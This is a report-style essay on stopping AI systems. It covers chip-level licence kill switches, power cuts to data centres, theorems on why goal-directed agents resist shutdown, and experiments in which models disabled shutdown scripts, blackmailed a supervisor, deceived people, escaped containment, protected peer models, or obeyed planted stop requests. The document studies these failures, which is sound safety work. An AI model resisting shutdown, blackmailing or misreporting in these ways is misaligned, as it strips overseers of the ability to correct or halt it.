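Cloud companies can already deny a customer computing power by suspending the account or restricting its share of the processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that customers can move to a provider in another jurisdiction and that this method does not affect people who own their chips. The paper describes enforcement built into the hardware itself as largely theoretical.

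The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It puts thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, on each AI chip. Every block controls some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as routing data in one direction or another, and performs it only while it has a current licence. A block works in four steps:

- It generates a random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever has the power to authorise the chip.
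- The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key, which never leaves the authoriser's hands.
- The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has fixed in its circuitry, and adds to its stored allowance of operations.
- Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops working.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Petrie estimates that a 128-bit number has about a one in 10²⁵ chance of matching an earlier licence, even after trillions of licences.

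This is a dead man's switch, which stops the machine unless someone keeps renewing permission. Petrie chose it because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. The large number of blocks makes the switch harder to defeat, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. Each block needs fewer than about 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

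As a stop button, though, the design is slow. Petrie suggests that licences should last for days, so that a network failure does not shut down lawful users. An authority that refused to renew a licence might therefore wait days for the chip to halt, which would stop everything running on it. Petrie mainly aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more stolen or diverted chips, for which a delay of days matters much less than in a control room. New chips also take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the old ones. A version in firmware, the built-in software of existing chips, could arrive sooner but would be easier to defeat by physical attack.

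### Cutting the power

Cutting an AI system's power seems to be the only way of stopping it that no software can resist. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US authorities could not lawfully do this fast enough. The study covers only the United States, but many of the obstacles it describes are physical and so could arise elsewhere.

Backup power is one obstacle to physically shutting down an AI agent. Data centres have their own supply to survive grid failures, and in two recent events it kept them running after they lost their grid connection. Another obstacle is finding the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could host an agent are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained its model.

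Colgan and colleagues place grid disconnection last of six responses because it is the most costly and least precise. The five before it are, in order, monitoring; voluntary disconnection from the network and withdrawal of credentials; shutdown of the model by its developer; shutdown of the facility by its operator; and compulsory disconnection from the internet. Each of these can fail. For example, the agent may hold credentials that no human knows about, or copies of the model may be running on machines that the developer does not control.

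In their example, a medium-sized firm adapts an agent from a licensed frontier model and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials for itself, and gives the firm false logs. If the private companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to shut the agent down is a court order, which takes time.

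They think a power cut is most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. They warn that a capable agent might cause several of the earlier failures at once, by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or by compromising the computers that would carry it out. Cutting the power is also unlikely to work if the agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

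## Why a system pursuing a goal may prevent its own shutdown

A system that can reach its goal only while it is running can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if it has no fear or wish to live. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes the resistance that experimenters have seen in recent agents to goal-directed activity combined with tools and awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct.

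*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes what an agent knows and wants, but only in the sense that the agent acts as if it knows and wants things, just as a chess program acts as if it values a rook above a knight.

### The incentive in numbers

Suppose an agent scores 10 points for finishing a task and 0 if someone stops it first, and it estimates a 30% chance of being stopped. It could prevent the stop, for example by disabling the script that would end its session. This always works, but the time and effort it takes lower the agent's score by 1 point.

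- Leaving the stop alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.
- Interfering is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

Interfering raises the expected score by 2, so an agent that maximizes expected score will interfere, even though it gets no points for surviving. The gain is the chance of a stop times the points the agent would lose if stopped, minus the points it loses by interfering. The gain disappears if the chance of a stop falls below 0.1 or if interfering loses the agent more than 3 points. Interference that sometimes fails still raises the expected score if it works more than one time in three.

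An obvious fix is to award the agent points for accepting a stop. Suppose the agent can also cause a stop, again losing 1 point to do so. Its expected scores are then as follows.

| Score for a stop | Leave the stop alone | Prevent it | Cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 19 |

The agent scores higher by preventing the stop if a stop is worth less than about 6.7 points, and by causing it if a stop is worth more than about 11.4. Between those values, it scores highest by not interfering. This range depends on the task. If the next job is worth 30 and a stop is still worth 10, not interfering yields 24 and preventing the stop yields 29. The range also narrows as the points deducted for interfering decrease. If preventing and causing a stop both deduct nothing, only a stop value of exactly 10 removes both incentives.

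Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove the general version in *Corrigibility*. If the reward for shutdown is low enough, the agent will give up some other reward to make a press of the button less likely, and if it is high enough, the agent will do the same to make a press more likely. An agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that people press it. For example, the load-shedding agent in the electricity network could cut off a hospital. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, considers this danger less serious and points out that an agent with access to its own off-button would press it.

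A stopped task can also have value to the agent because of what happens after the stop. Suppose the load-shedding agent's goal is to keep the region supplied, and a fixed routine takes over when the engineer presses stop. If the routine's result is worth 8 by the agent's own measure, leaving the stop alone yields 9.4 and interfering yields only 9. A good safe state would therefore weaken the agent's incentive to resist as well as protect customers. This works only if the agent's goal concerns the state of the network. If training rewarded the agent for finishing the job on its own, the routine's result would be worth nothing by the agent's measure.

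### Why the goal hardly matters

Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008) that self-protection is one of several "drives" in advanced AI systems, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He explains in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a robot that is off plays no more chess, so any action that lets people turn it off scores very low by the robot's own measure.

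The same argument applies beyond chess, since a system that designs drugs or balances an electricity network also gets less done when it is off. Philosophers call staying in operation an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for reaching another goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones.

Omohundro also gives a reason to expect advanced systems to pursue goals consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, using up time and energy and never ending up better off. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, and a system able to improve itself would have reason to remove them. That prediction concerns systems that can examine and rewrite themselves, but the chess argument needs less. It needs an agent that meets three conditions:

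- **It plans.** It chooses actions by their expected effects on its goal.
- **It represents the stop.** Its input or training tells it that people may halt it, and what would follow.
- **It can affect the stop.** It can do so through its tools, or by persuading or deceiving the people involved.

MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, plans its moves but fails the other two conditions. Thornley observes that it does not know that people could shut it down, and that it could not stop them. Soares and colleagues likewise expect the problem only in agents with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating their programmers.

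An external stop addresses the last condition by putting the controls out of the agent's reach. The agent still has an incentive to prevent shutdown, however, and if it can send messages, it may try to persuade the engineer not to press the button.

### Five demands on an agent with a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues set out what the goals of an agent with a shutdown button would have to achieve:

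1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It builds other agents, including successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

The second and third demands are hard to meet together because, as the numerical example shows, fixing one fault can create the other. The fourth demand rules out an agent that obeys the button while a copy of it keeps running elsewhere. Soares and colleagues examined several designs and found none that met all five demands.

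They were also sceptical of simply adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. The agent would still gain from keeping its operators away from the button, so it would have reason to look for methods the penalties don't cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

### Thornley's three theorems

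The results of Soares and colleagues concern agents that maximise an expected score. Thornley proves three theorems that apply more widely. In the basic setting, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The options differ only in how likely they make a press.

The First Theorem connects preferences to actions. An agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers the opposite outcome will reliably try to cause one. The proof has six premises:

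- The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges an action by what it expects to do next.
- It does not care about the act of tampering as such, only about what follows from it.
- If it regards two prospects as equally good, shifting probability between them makes no difference to it.
- Its ranking is transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
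- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B, and the reverse also holds.

Preventing someone from pressing the stop button makes the outcome where it stays unpressed more likely, so an agent that prefers that outcome will also prefer to prevent the press. Most of the argument's premises require only minimal good sense from the agent. The premise about tampering is the exception, because designers might hope to train an agent to treat avoiding tampering as a goal in itself.

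An agent could avoid this result by having no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom lack such a preference. The theorem still assumes that preferences are transitive and do not depend on what other options are available. It also assumes completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two prospects and is exactly indifferent between them if it prefers neither. Under these assumptions, if the agent has no preference between A and B, anything better than A is also better than B, and anything worse than A is also worse than B.

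Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Its run before shutdown can be short or long, and in either case it finds between zero and five facts. A useful agent should prefer more facts to fewer when two runs are equally long. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one, because it prefers four facts in a long run to three. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, so it is indifferent in at most six and has a preference in at least 30. In many of those 30 or more cases, by the First Theorem, it has a reason to tamper with the button.

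Tampering usually requires some sacrifice, which the Third Theorem takes into account. The theorem again assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of what else is on offer. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when it is shut down. If the agent is patient, meaning that it will accept less now for enough more later, it will prefer to give up some early achievement to prevent or cause a later shutdown, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

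Suppose the fact-discovering agent would rather find 101 facts in the second period than 50 in the first, and that it places no value on an extra period in which it finds nothing. Then it would rather find nothing in the first period and 101 facts in the second than find 50 in the first and shut down. It is willing to give up the 50 facts, and the resources that would have produced them, to prevent the shutdown.

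An agent's usefulness trades off against its willingness to accept shutdown. An agent that makes finer distinctions between outcomes will more often have a preference about whether the button is pressed, and a more patient agent will give up more to act on that preference. Developers could train an impatient agent by reducing the reward for later results, but this limits what it can do. Load shedding, for example, requires patience because the agent must disconnect customers using 50 megawatts now to keep the region supplied ten minutes later.

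The theorems show that an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their premises, not that every useful agent will resist shutdown. This result has guided the search for solutions, including agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley doubts that training an aversion to tampering would be enough. An agent trained not to block the button might still hide its errors, build a decoy button or enlist another agent. Nobody can yet inspect a system well enough to know whether it has learned a general aversion or only a list of forbidden actions, or whether the aversion would hold when the stakes are higher than in training.

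### Agents with more than one goal

An agent might not try to stay in operation even if doing so would help it reach a goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI agent might similarly value obedience to its operators. In the numerical example, interfering gains 2, so an agent that counted disobedience as a loss of more than 2 would not interfere.

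A request to stop can also change what an agent believes and prefers. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. He argues that Thornley's First Theorem covers only an agent's preferences before anyone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing may be harmful, an idea the off-switch game models formally. After such a request, an agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to tampering, and the premise that it is indifferent to tampering would then be false.

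These objections defeat the claim that a goal by itself guarantees resistance, but they are less reassuring about an ordinary stop. Thorstad disputes the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, and he does not expect critics to deny that some current systems resist in some situations. When the engineer presses stop because of the dialysis clinic, the agent may calculate that stopping will black out the region and conclude that the engineer has made a mistake. It then gives the request little weight as evidence, and whether it stops depends on how strongly its training favoured obedience.

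Theorists have also tried to estimate which goals training is likely to produce. In a 2023 result that Thorstad discusses, Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it perform optimally in training. They then consider an unfamiliar situation where one action leads to shutdown and others lead to states the agent can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, every reward function that favours shutdown has an equally likely counterpart that favours one of the other states. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to choose shutdown.

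Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because it would mean that a system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned nothing about stealing an albino snake. The criticism is persuasive, since modern models apply much of what they learn from familiar cases to new ones, but only tests can establish whether they do so for stop requests.

### Whether language models pursue goals consistently

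All these arguments assume that a system pursues a goal fairly consistently, which language models may not do. According to *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a language model is not an optimiser before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and making it act as one takes considerable effort.

The researchers usually asked each model each question at least 30 times. They split its errors into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. They measured incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose errors have no consistent direction.

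On science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice safety questions, the models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned or acted more. Harder questions take longer, which may explain part of the trend, but longer attempts at the same science question or programming task were also more incoherent than shorter ones. On one question about disconnection, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate an optimisation procedure. As model size increased, the models' ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to keep pursuing it over many steps.

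On this evidence, an agent in a control room might be more likely to behave erratically than to scheme against the engineer. But an agent that disables its stop button in one run out of fifty, for no stable reason, still leaves the engineer unable to stop it in that run, and a short series of tests could easily miss the problem.

Variance in errors is also a doubtful measure of whether a system has a goal. A blog post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning. A chess player who loses every game through a different blunder has highly variable errors but still wants to win. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge a limit to their findings, since they believe their tasks had well-specified objectives and worry that where developers specify the training objective badly, the resulting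 consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Rewarding an agent for finishing tasks, regardless of whether it accepted a stop, would be a badly specified objective of that kind.

Commercial pressure may also make agents more consistent. A comment on an earlier essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, argues that less coherent systems will struggle to compete in the marketplace and possibly in training too. Training on long tasks could produce this consistency. If the reward comes only at the end, a run that halts halfway gets no reward, so training strengthens whatever kept the successful runs going, which could include persistence, checking intermediate results, and working around obstacles. An agent could therefore learn to treat a stop as another obstacle even if nobody rewarded it for resisting shutdown.

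In one direct test, reinforcement learning did not steadily increase a model's reasoning about evading shutdown and similar behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. At 16 stages of training, the model answered the same 76 prompts about topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model judged whether each response contained reasoning of that sort. The share that did was 25.0% before preference training and reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% early in the reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8% by the end.

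The fall is evidence against the simple view that more reinforcement learning always means more self-preservation. But the prompts tested what the model wrote, not what it did with real tools, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses at the peak. The training also differed from long agent tasks in which an interruption loses the agent the whole reward. Results from one model may also not carry over to others. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured such behaviour in agents, and two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases.

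### High-risk systems outside the argument

Many high-risk systems have no incentive to resist being stopped. A credit-scoring classifier, for example, uses patterns in past loans to turn an applicant's data into a score. The score may be unfair or inaccurate, but it is the same whether or not someone is about to switch the system off.

| System | Plans | Represents its stop | Can affect its stop |
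|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring classifier | No | No | No |
| Program that searches for the best allocation of work shifts | Yes | No | No |
| Load-shedding agent whose stop is out of its tools' reach | Yes | Yes | Only through people |
| Load-shedding agent that can edit its own controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ability to plan is not enough to make a system prevent its own shutdown. The shift-allocation program may compare millions of schedules, but it cannot schedule its own operation. An ordinary stop with a backup against faults should be enough for both this program and the classifier.

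A system can move down the table even if its original component doesn't change. Suppose a bank connects the credit-scoring classifier to an agent that reads emails, requests missing documents and decides on loans, and gives the agent administrator rights on the server where it runs. The classifier is still passive, but the stop duty applies to the whole system, which now includes a part that can plan, read about its own shutdown and act on what it reads.

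## What language models do when faced with a shutdown

A model with an incentive to avoid shutdown may still allow it, because its training also rewards following instructions. Researchers therefore test what models do. In a typical test, a model works on a task, learns partway through that a shutdown is coming, and either lets it happen or interferes. Interference rates run from 0% to 97%, and changing a few words in the instructions can shift a single model's rate across most of that range.

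### The unfinished maths problems

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested thirteen language models for shutdown resistance in more than 100,000 trials. Thorstad calls the study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance.

The model had to solve a list of simple maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. An obedient model would run the command anyway and leave the remaining problems unsolved. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems.

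The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, interfered with the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Thorstad reports that a request in the user's message to comply with the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still interfered in 67% of trials when told in the message that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the shutdown was given priority over "literally any other instruction".

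These models date from 2025 and their developers have since released newer ones, so the rates are out of date. The models' sensitivity to wording is of more lasting interest, as is the effect of where the instruction is placed. Developers put their standing instructions in the system prompt, which the model receives before any user message, and they generally train models to give it precedence. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to allow the shutdown when the instruction was in the system prompt. The provider of the load-shedding agent would naturally put it there, since the engineer on shift may never write to the agent.

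Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to. The highest rate Thorstad gives for such an instruction in the user's message is 72%, so the 97% presumably comes from a variant with less effective wording or placement.

Thorstad considers the experiment weak evidence about catastrophic risk because continuing the maths would harm nobody, the study used a single task, and the problem lay largely with Grok 4, one of thirteen models. The last objection holds only when the instructions mention shutdown. When they didn't, o3 and GPT-5 also interfered about nine times in ten, and a company that builds an agent may not think to mention shutdown in its instructions.

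### A stop button on a robot dog

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a physical version of the experiment. A language model received images from a robot dog's camera and sent the robot movement commands to patrol a room. The room contained a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" that, when pressed, would shut the robot down at its next action. After the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and in 52 of 100 trials in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the interference but did not eliminate it in simulation.

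With only ten trials, the true rate for the real robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the two results do not clearly differ.

For the stop duty, the button's design matters more than the rate. The robot had a physical button in plain view that a person could press quickly, which is close to what Article 14(4)(e) describes. But the button worked through software that the model could reach, whereas an ordinary emergency stop cuts the power through a separate path.

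### Three explanations

Resistance to shutdown has three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The model may be acting to preserve itself, as if staying in operation had value apart from any task. The instructions may be ambiguous, because they tell the model to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, but not which takes priority. Or reinforcement learning may have left the model with a habit of finishing tasks regardless of obstacles.

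| Explanation | If the instructions clearly put shutdown first | If the task is already finished | If the shutdown is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Resistance continues | Resistance continues | Resistance increases |
| Ambiguous instructions | Resistance disappears | Resistance disappears | No change |
| Habit of finishing tasks | Resistance decreases but may not disappear | Resistance disappears | Little change |

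A follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, favoured ambiguity as the explanation for the resistance. According to Thorstad, they strengthened the request and told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to fetch the next problem. All three stopped resisting. They also did not resist when told that the shutdown would wipe the model and make way for a more capable one, although self-preservation should have been strongest in that case.

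The DeepMind researchers also moved the shutdown to the end, after the models had submitted their answers. With no work left to finish, the models complied every time. This is evidence against self-preservation as the explanation, but it fits both of the others.

In an early round of the Palisade experiment, however, warning models that they would never run again made all of them interfere more often. Perhaps models have a weak tendency towards self-preservation that clear instructions override. They may also have been imitating fiction, since their training data include many stories about machines that fight to stay on, and such a dramatic warning could prompt a model to continue the story.

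Ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation either. It could explain why a model hesitates or chooses inconsistently, but o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 nearly always chose the maths over allowing the shutdown. Their training must have made them favour the maths, most likely by giving them a habit of finishing tasks. The Palisade team also proposes a drive to complete the assigned task, according to ScienceAlert. The two explanations are compatible, because a model can fall back on habit when an instruction is unclear.

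Direct evidence that reinforcement learning creates the habit is thin, and the training results of Alparslan and colleagues do not clearly support the idea.

The explanations call for different remedies, so a provider needs to know which is right. If ambiguity is the cause, a carefully written instruction may be enough, but if the cause is a trained habit, the resistance could return in any situation that the instruction does not quite fit. Overseers also tend to press stop while a task is unfinished, as the engineer does after the third district, which is when these models resisted.

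Some models also act to protect other models, which none of the three explanations predicts. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which this "peer preservation" became more frequent when the models had information that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing patterns in human data or may have a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents. Either tendency would be a problem for stop mechanisms that rely on one model to halt another, as OpenAI's Control Room partly does.

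### Blackmail and ordinary misconduct

The best-known case of shutdown resistance involves blackmail. Lynch and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. As Thorstad recounts, the model could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

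In another version, the model had no explicit goal and its replacement had the same priorities. Most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail. The need to finish a task does not explain this well, since the replacement would have carried on the same work. The researchers suspected a combination of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and distrust of the setup.

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in much calmer situations. Nobody in the scenarios asked for anything harmful, and the agent always had at least one harmless way to deal with its problem. Agents took a risky action 15.8% of the time in scenarios built around a threatened shutdown or restriction, compared with an average of 20.9% across all scenarios and 26.0% in those where the agent could save effort by taking a shortcut. In scenarios where the risk was blackmail,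 the rate was 0.3%.

The 15.8% figure counts actions such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data in a situation where the agent has a motive to avoid shutdown. It doesn't measure how often agents refuse to stop, because an agent could do any of these things and still halt when somebody presses the button.

The two studies differ mostly in how much pressure they put on the model. The blackmail scenario combines an imminent shutdown with compromising information about the person responsible, which makes blackmail an unusually obvious option. Chen and colleagues left room for an ordinary solution. They also suggest that models recognise blackmail easily because safety policies and training data define it clearly. Less clear-cut misconduct was much more common, with rates of 37.0% for deception and 41.5% for disclosing sensitive data.

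The blackmail test therefore shows that a model can behave this way under extreme conditions, but the calmer scenarios are a better guide to its everyday behavior. In the control room, an agent would be more likely to leave an error out of its log than to threaten the engineer.

Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents' actions were risky. Human annotators agreed with it in 95% of the 60 cases they checked, so errors in its judgments are unlikely to explain the large differences between kinds of misconduct.

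### Stop requests to models of 2026

The newest and broadest results come from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Thornley, who proved the three theorems on shutdown. The team took records of agents working on software tasks, cut each one off at some point, and inserted a shutdown request. The model being tested then had to respond as if it had been doing the work. It could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the request comes from the trusted operator.

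The test used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between real developers and coding agents). Each was run with seven models, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

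A smaller set of trials left out the trusted operator and the signature check, so the request was just text. The researchers also planted stop requests in files and query results that the agent read. Nobody with authority had issued these, so the right response was to ignore them.

| Model | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench, with signature check | Failed to stop, Terminal-Bench, without check | Failed to stop, SWE-chat, with check | Planted requests obeyed, without check |
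|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3% in any collection when the check was available. Comparing this with the rates of around 90% for o3 and GPT-5 in the maths experiment doesn't show that developers have nearly solved the problem. In the maths experiment the model could reach the shutdown mechanism, whereas in ShutdownMod it only had to answer a request, and on the two benchmarks nothing executed its commands. A model could do well on ShutdownMod and still interfere with a shutdown mechanism it could reach.

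The signature check may also have helped less than the table suggests. The trials that included it also gave the model a defined procedure for stopping and a reminder in each request. Clearer instructions had a large effect in the maths experiment, and they may account for part of the improvement here. Many of the Terminal-Bench failures came from Qwen calling the request suspicious, and in those cases it rarely used the check, which would have shown whether the request was genuine.

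Some models confirmed that the shutdown request was genuine and kept working anyway. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had successfully verified the request. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Doubt about who was asking doesn't easily explain this behavior, which looks like a habit of finishing tasks.

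The number of failures also varied with the wording of the request. One of the six requests told the agent that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. It produced the fewest failures in all three collections, although it was the only one that did not explicitly order the agent to stop. The task-completion explanation predicts this result, because cancelling the task removes the reason to finish it. Another request warned the agent that it had used 95% of its budget and ordered it to terminate, which had the opposite effect in some cases. Kimi K3 responded that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without the signature check, the budget warning had the highest failure rates of any wording, 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench.

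In 18.5% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop without asking for more time but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake with the controls than resistance. The agent would still be running, but clearer options might prevent the mistake.

Agents that failed to comply often did not say so. In 385 of the 502 failures in the trials without the signature check, the agent neither openly refused nor asked to postpone, and most of these agents went on with the task. An engineer who waited for the agent to object would therefore miss most of the failures. The substations' record of incoming requests would be a better way to detect them.

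Zero failures on SWE-chat is also limited evidence. Each model's 3,000 responses came from only 50 recorded sessions, and responses within a session resemble one another. The tasks were also all in software engineering, where the worst result of stopping halfway is usually an unfinished program. None involved a situation like an overloaded power line, where the agent would have a serious argument for continuing.

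### Obeying the wrong person

An agent can also fail by stopping when it should not. A model that cannot tell who is asking will sometimes obey a planted request or ignore a genuine one. The last column of the table shows that several of the models that were best at obeying genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with a planted one. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 planted requests, while Qwen 3.8 27B, which resisted genuine requests most often on Terminal-Bench, obeyed none. Fable 5 obeyed only one, but without a signature check it also ignored 23% of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench.

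*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in agents that ran continuously for two weeks with their own email accounts, files and chat channels. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. One changed their display name to "Chris", the name of the person who owned an agent called Ash. In a channel where Ash had already dealt with this researcher, it noticed that the user ID had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange, and Ash accepted the false identity.

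Ash is the agent mentioned earlier that deleted its own memory files and gave a stranger its administrator rights. It is less clear whether Ash also completed the shutdown. The case summary lists a system shutdown among the commands Ash obeyed, but one caption describes the agent only as beginning to prepare it.

In a separate case, the same agent, Ash, refused to delete its memory file. A researcher who was not its owner had spent a long time blaming it for a real mistake and demanding ever larger concessions. Ash agreed to many of them but declined to "cease existing as a coherent agent". The refusal would be stronger evidence of self-preservation if Ash had not wiped the same kind of file for someone it took to be its owner. Apparent authority seems to have mattered more than any fixed attachment to its own continuity, although two episodes with one agent cannot establish a pattern.

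An outsider could also use one agent against another. A different researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules stored in a document that the researcher could still edit. The researcher then added a "security test day" on which agents should try to shut one another down. Ash sent a second agent a manipulative email to try to make it shut down.

Obeying a fake stop order could be as dangerous for the electricity network as refusing a real one. If the agent obeyed any message that looked like an order to halt, an attacker could wait for an overload and then disable the agent with one line of text in a maintenance report.

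### Escapes and a withdrawal

OpenAI's agents escaped containment in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, but according to Perez they did not defy an order to stop. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automated scorer worked.

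That motive resembles the habit of finishing tasks more than an attempt to survive.

In September 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Such an attack compromises software that other organisations then install. Here too, the model exceeded its authority rather than refusing to stop, but an attack of this kind could give an agent access to machines that its overseer does not control.

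A developer can stop a model by cutting off access to it, which requires nothing from the model. Anthropic did this with two frontier models in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and it completed their return on 1 July. The company disputed whether the government had good reason for the order, but nobody doubted that it could comply.

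### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects nearly all of the laboratory results. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had run an expanded set of blackmail-type scenarios but declined to report the full results because the model often remarked that it was in a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. Anthropic expected that Haiku 4.5 also recognised the scenarios as tests when it did not say so, and did not trust the results to show how the model would act in a real emergency.

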